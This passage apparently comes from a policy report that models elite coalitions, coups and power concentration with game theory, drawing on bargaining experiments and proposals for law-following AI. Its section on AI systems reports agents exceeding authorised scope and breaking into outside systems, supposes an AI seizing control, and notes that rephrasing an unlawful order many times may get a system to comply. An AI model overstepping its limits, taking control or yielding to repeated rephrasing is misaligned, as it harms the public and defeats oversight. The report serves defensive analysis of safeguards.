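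This surprised the researchers, because the senior group was more patient and better at strategic reasoning, and people with those traits generally demanded less. Within the senior group, people with more experience demanded more. Experience may teach people to insist on a good share, or people who don't insist may be less likely to reach senior positions.

People who insist on a fair share for themselves do not necessarily want equality for everyone. LeVeck and colleagues mention research that found no link between rejecting low offers and generosity in other games. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Sophisticated behavioral economics experiment reveals elites prefer policies that benefit elites* (2015) quotes researchers who found that elite Americans value equality less than other Americans do, even when they consider themselves progressive. An investor might therefore refuse to take less than the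 general but be content to leave outsiders with very little.

How people bargain also depends on who is on the other side. In *How Do Politicians Bargain?* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2023), 1,100 sitting politicians in five countries played ultimatum games. The politicians offered more to people from their own party and demanded less from them. This bias was about twice as strong towards citizens as towards fellow politicians. If powerful people behave the same way, they may find it easier to make deals with rivals inside the ruling group than with the rivals' supporters outside it.

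It is hard to say how much of this carries over to a struggle for power. The sums would be enormous, and the Indian evidence suggests that people accept insulting offers when a lot is at stake. But a year's income means less to someone who is already rich. If the value of income rises with its square root, an extra 20 units is worth only about a tenth as much to someone who has 2,000 as to someone who has 10. A billionaire could therefore reject an insulting offer more easily than a villager could. The players in these games were also anonymous, whereas a general's officers would see him accept a humiliating share.

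The models can include such motives if we know how strong they are. Suppose each member counts every unit below an equal share as an extra loss of half a unit. An offer of 12 is then worth only 8 to the investor, who would refuse it and keep the 10 units from before the takeover. Each member now needs at least 13.3 units to join, so the amount left to bargain over falls from 30 to 20. In this example, a sense of fairness rules out some deals, which makes the result easier to predict.

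If we add motives only after we know what somebody did, the theory can explain anything. We have to estimate them beforehand, as the experiments try to, and then check whether the predictions improve. Some people may refuse whatever they are offered. An officer who won't fire on a crowd because he thinks it is murder won't change his mind for a larger salary.

### Organisations that disagree with themselves

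The invented company has so far made decisions like one person. Suppose it actually has three directors, who rank their choices differently.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First director | Join the takeover | Stay out | Tell the police |
| Second director | Stay out | Tell the police | Join the takeover |
| Third director | Tell the police | Join the takeover | Stay out |

By two votes to one, the directors prefer joining to staying out, staying out to telling the police, and telling the police to joining. So the company has no consistent ranking of the three options, although each director does. If the directors first choose between joining and staying out, and then compare the winner with telling the police, they tell the police. If they first choose between staying out and telling the police, and then compare the winner with joining, they join.

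In the 2023 dispute at OpenAI, the board, the chief executive and the staff wanted different things. Governments have even more such divisions. We can often treat a disciplined organisation as a single actor, and modelling every employee would be impractical. But we cannot use a model that treats an army as a single actor to predict whether its soldiers will obey, because the model already assumes that they will.

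People can also misjudge their chances, and overconfidence alone can break up a group that could have lasted. Suppose each of three members has a true success chance of 30 per cent. An equal split holds, because each member needs 30 per cent of the income and gets a third. If each overestimates that chance by a fifth, each demands 36 per cent. The demands then add up to 108 per cent of the income, so they can't all be met and the group breaks up.

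A member may mistakenly attempt a betrayal even if the members are not overconfident on average. Suppose each is equally likely to put the chance of success at 20, 30 or 40 per cent. The average estimate, 30 per cent, is correct, but anyone who thinks the chance is 40 per cent will attempt a betrayal. With three members, there is about a 70 per cent chance that at least one makes this mistake, which may ruin them all.

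Politicians make mistakes of this sort. Sheffer and colleagues cite research showing that politicians often do no better than other people on standard decision tasks and regularly misread public opinion, even though their jobs depend on reading it correctly.

Mistakes can also hold a group together. If each member's true chance is 40 per cent, no division can satisfy all three. But if each thinks it is only 32 per cent, an equal split satisfies them all, so better information doesn't always make a coalition more stable. An AI adviser that corrected the members' estimates would protect the group in the earlier case and break it up in this one. An adviser that flattered its users might make overconfidence worse.

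### AI systems that may refuse or go too far

This report has so far mostly treated automated labour as an obedient tool, apart from possible hidden loyalties. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their authorised scope during security tests and broken into outside organisations' systems. This doesn't show that the agents wanted power, but someone planning a coup couldn't safely assume that such systems would do only what they were told.

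Unreliable robots may make betrayal less attractive. If the general would have a 50 per cent chance of success with obedient robots, and they have a 60 per cent chance of obeying, his overall chance is 30 per cent, so a third of the income is enough to keep him loyal. But if the AI might take control for itself, it becomes a fourth party that has to be satisfied. If the three members each need 30 per cent of the income, only 10 per cent is left for the AI. That would be too little for an AI that wanted income and had a 15 per cent chance of taking over, but nobody knows what an AI would want or how much of it would be enough.

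An AI system could also refuse because its designers want it to. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government and other high-stakes settings should serve their users only within the law and refuse illegal orders, especially those that violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this restraint "AI henchmen". A henchman obeys the law only if breaking it might get its user into trouble. Fear of prison or a lawsuit may deter a human official from carrying out an unlawful order, but it doesn't deter an AI system. If henchmen replaced soldiers and officials, an aspiring dictator would face fewer people who might refuse orders.

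In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight suffers permanent damage. Under American law, the prisoner could sue a human warden but not an AI warden that did the same thing, because the relevant statute applies only to persons. In a state with strong legal immunity, the prisoner might then have no remedy at all.

Current AI systems can already read and reason about ordinary legal texts, so the proposal doesn't require programmers to translate every statute into code. But O'Keefe and colleagues don't expect AI agents to follow the law by default, and they want the law to bar agents from certain government jobs unless someone has shown that they follow it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) add in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* that this check should include cases where someone tells the agents to break the law.

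It is difficult to test whether an AI system will refuse unlawful orders. A system that obeys one such order in 50, at random, still has about a 13 per cent chance of refusing all 100 orders in a test. A plotter could not safely ask an army officer 50 times to join a coup, but could try 50 different wordings on this system and have a 64 per cent chance that it obeys at least once.

Copies of the same system also tend to behave alike. In the earlier example, a plot that needed 50 officers, each with a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, had about an 8 per cent chance of going ahead. If 50 copies of one AI system replaced the officers and all made the same decision, with a 5 per cent chance of reporting the plot, it would go ahead 95 per cent of the time. But a system that reliably refuses would stop the plot every time.

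Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, examines the legal basis and technical feasibility of law-following AI. The proposal is legally novel because it would give AI agents duties without the full rights of a legal person. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) considers more broadly how legal rules, principles and methods could guide the design of AI systems. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI in August 2025, though the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not report a consensus.

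The law may also change. A system that refuses unlawful orders could stop the company, the general and the investor from taking over. But if they got control of the legislature by other means, they could make many of their orders lawful. The same system might then protect them from one another by refusing to help the general arrest his partners. Law-following AI would therefore be most useful to outsiders while they still have a say in what the law is.

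### Concentration without a deal

Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them, doesn't require anyone to join a coalition, and neither does accumulating wealth through ordinary saving. Suppose one family owns 1 per cent of a country's wealth and its fortune grows by 10 per cent a year, while everyone else's grows by 3 per cent. The family would own about 7 per cent after 30 years and half after 70. If AI made its fortune grow by 20 per cent a year instead, the family would own half in about 30 years.

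No one in this example has made an agreement that a partner could break. Even if we showed that elite coalitions are unstable, we would therefore learn little about whether the family will end up dominating the country. That finding could even be misleading, because people who watch only for secret deals may not notice a slow change in ownership. Very wealthy people can also buy influence over newspapers and elections, which makes the change harder to reverse.

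Game theory still applies to the people who could prevent this. Millions of voters might gain from a tax on the family's fortune, but they would face Olson's collective action problem. But the theory can't predict the growth rates, which depend on technology, taxes and luck.

### Which facts to look for

The models are still useful for checking arguments. For example, mutual distrust alone doesn't rule out an AI company and a president ruling together, because some divisions of the gains can keep even distrustful partners loyal. Anyone arguing that they could never rule together needs a further claim, such as that their chances of removing each other add up to more than 100 per cent or that one partner is rapidly getting stronger.

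We can also use the models to see which facts matter most. In an earlier example, the general had a 40 per cent chance of success in a coup that cost one year of the group's income, and with a δ of 0.95 he needed 35 per cent of the income to stay loyal. If the coup cost twice as much, he would still need 30 per cent. If instead his chance of success were half as high, he would need only 15 per cent. In this example, a safeguard that makes a coup less likely to work would therefore do much more to keep him loyal than one that makes it more expensive.

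Finding out about such safeguards is often easier than measuring anyone's power. A parliament can ask who can change the instructions of its automated police and how many people must approve an order. It can also have independent testers give those systems unlawful orders and see how often the systems refuse.
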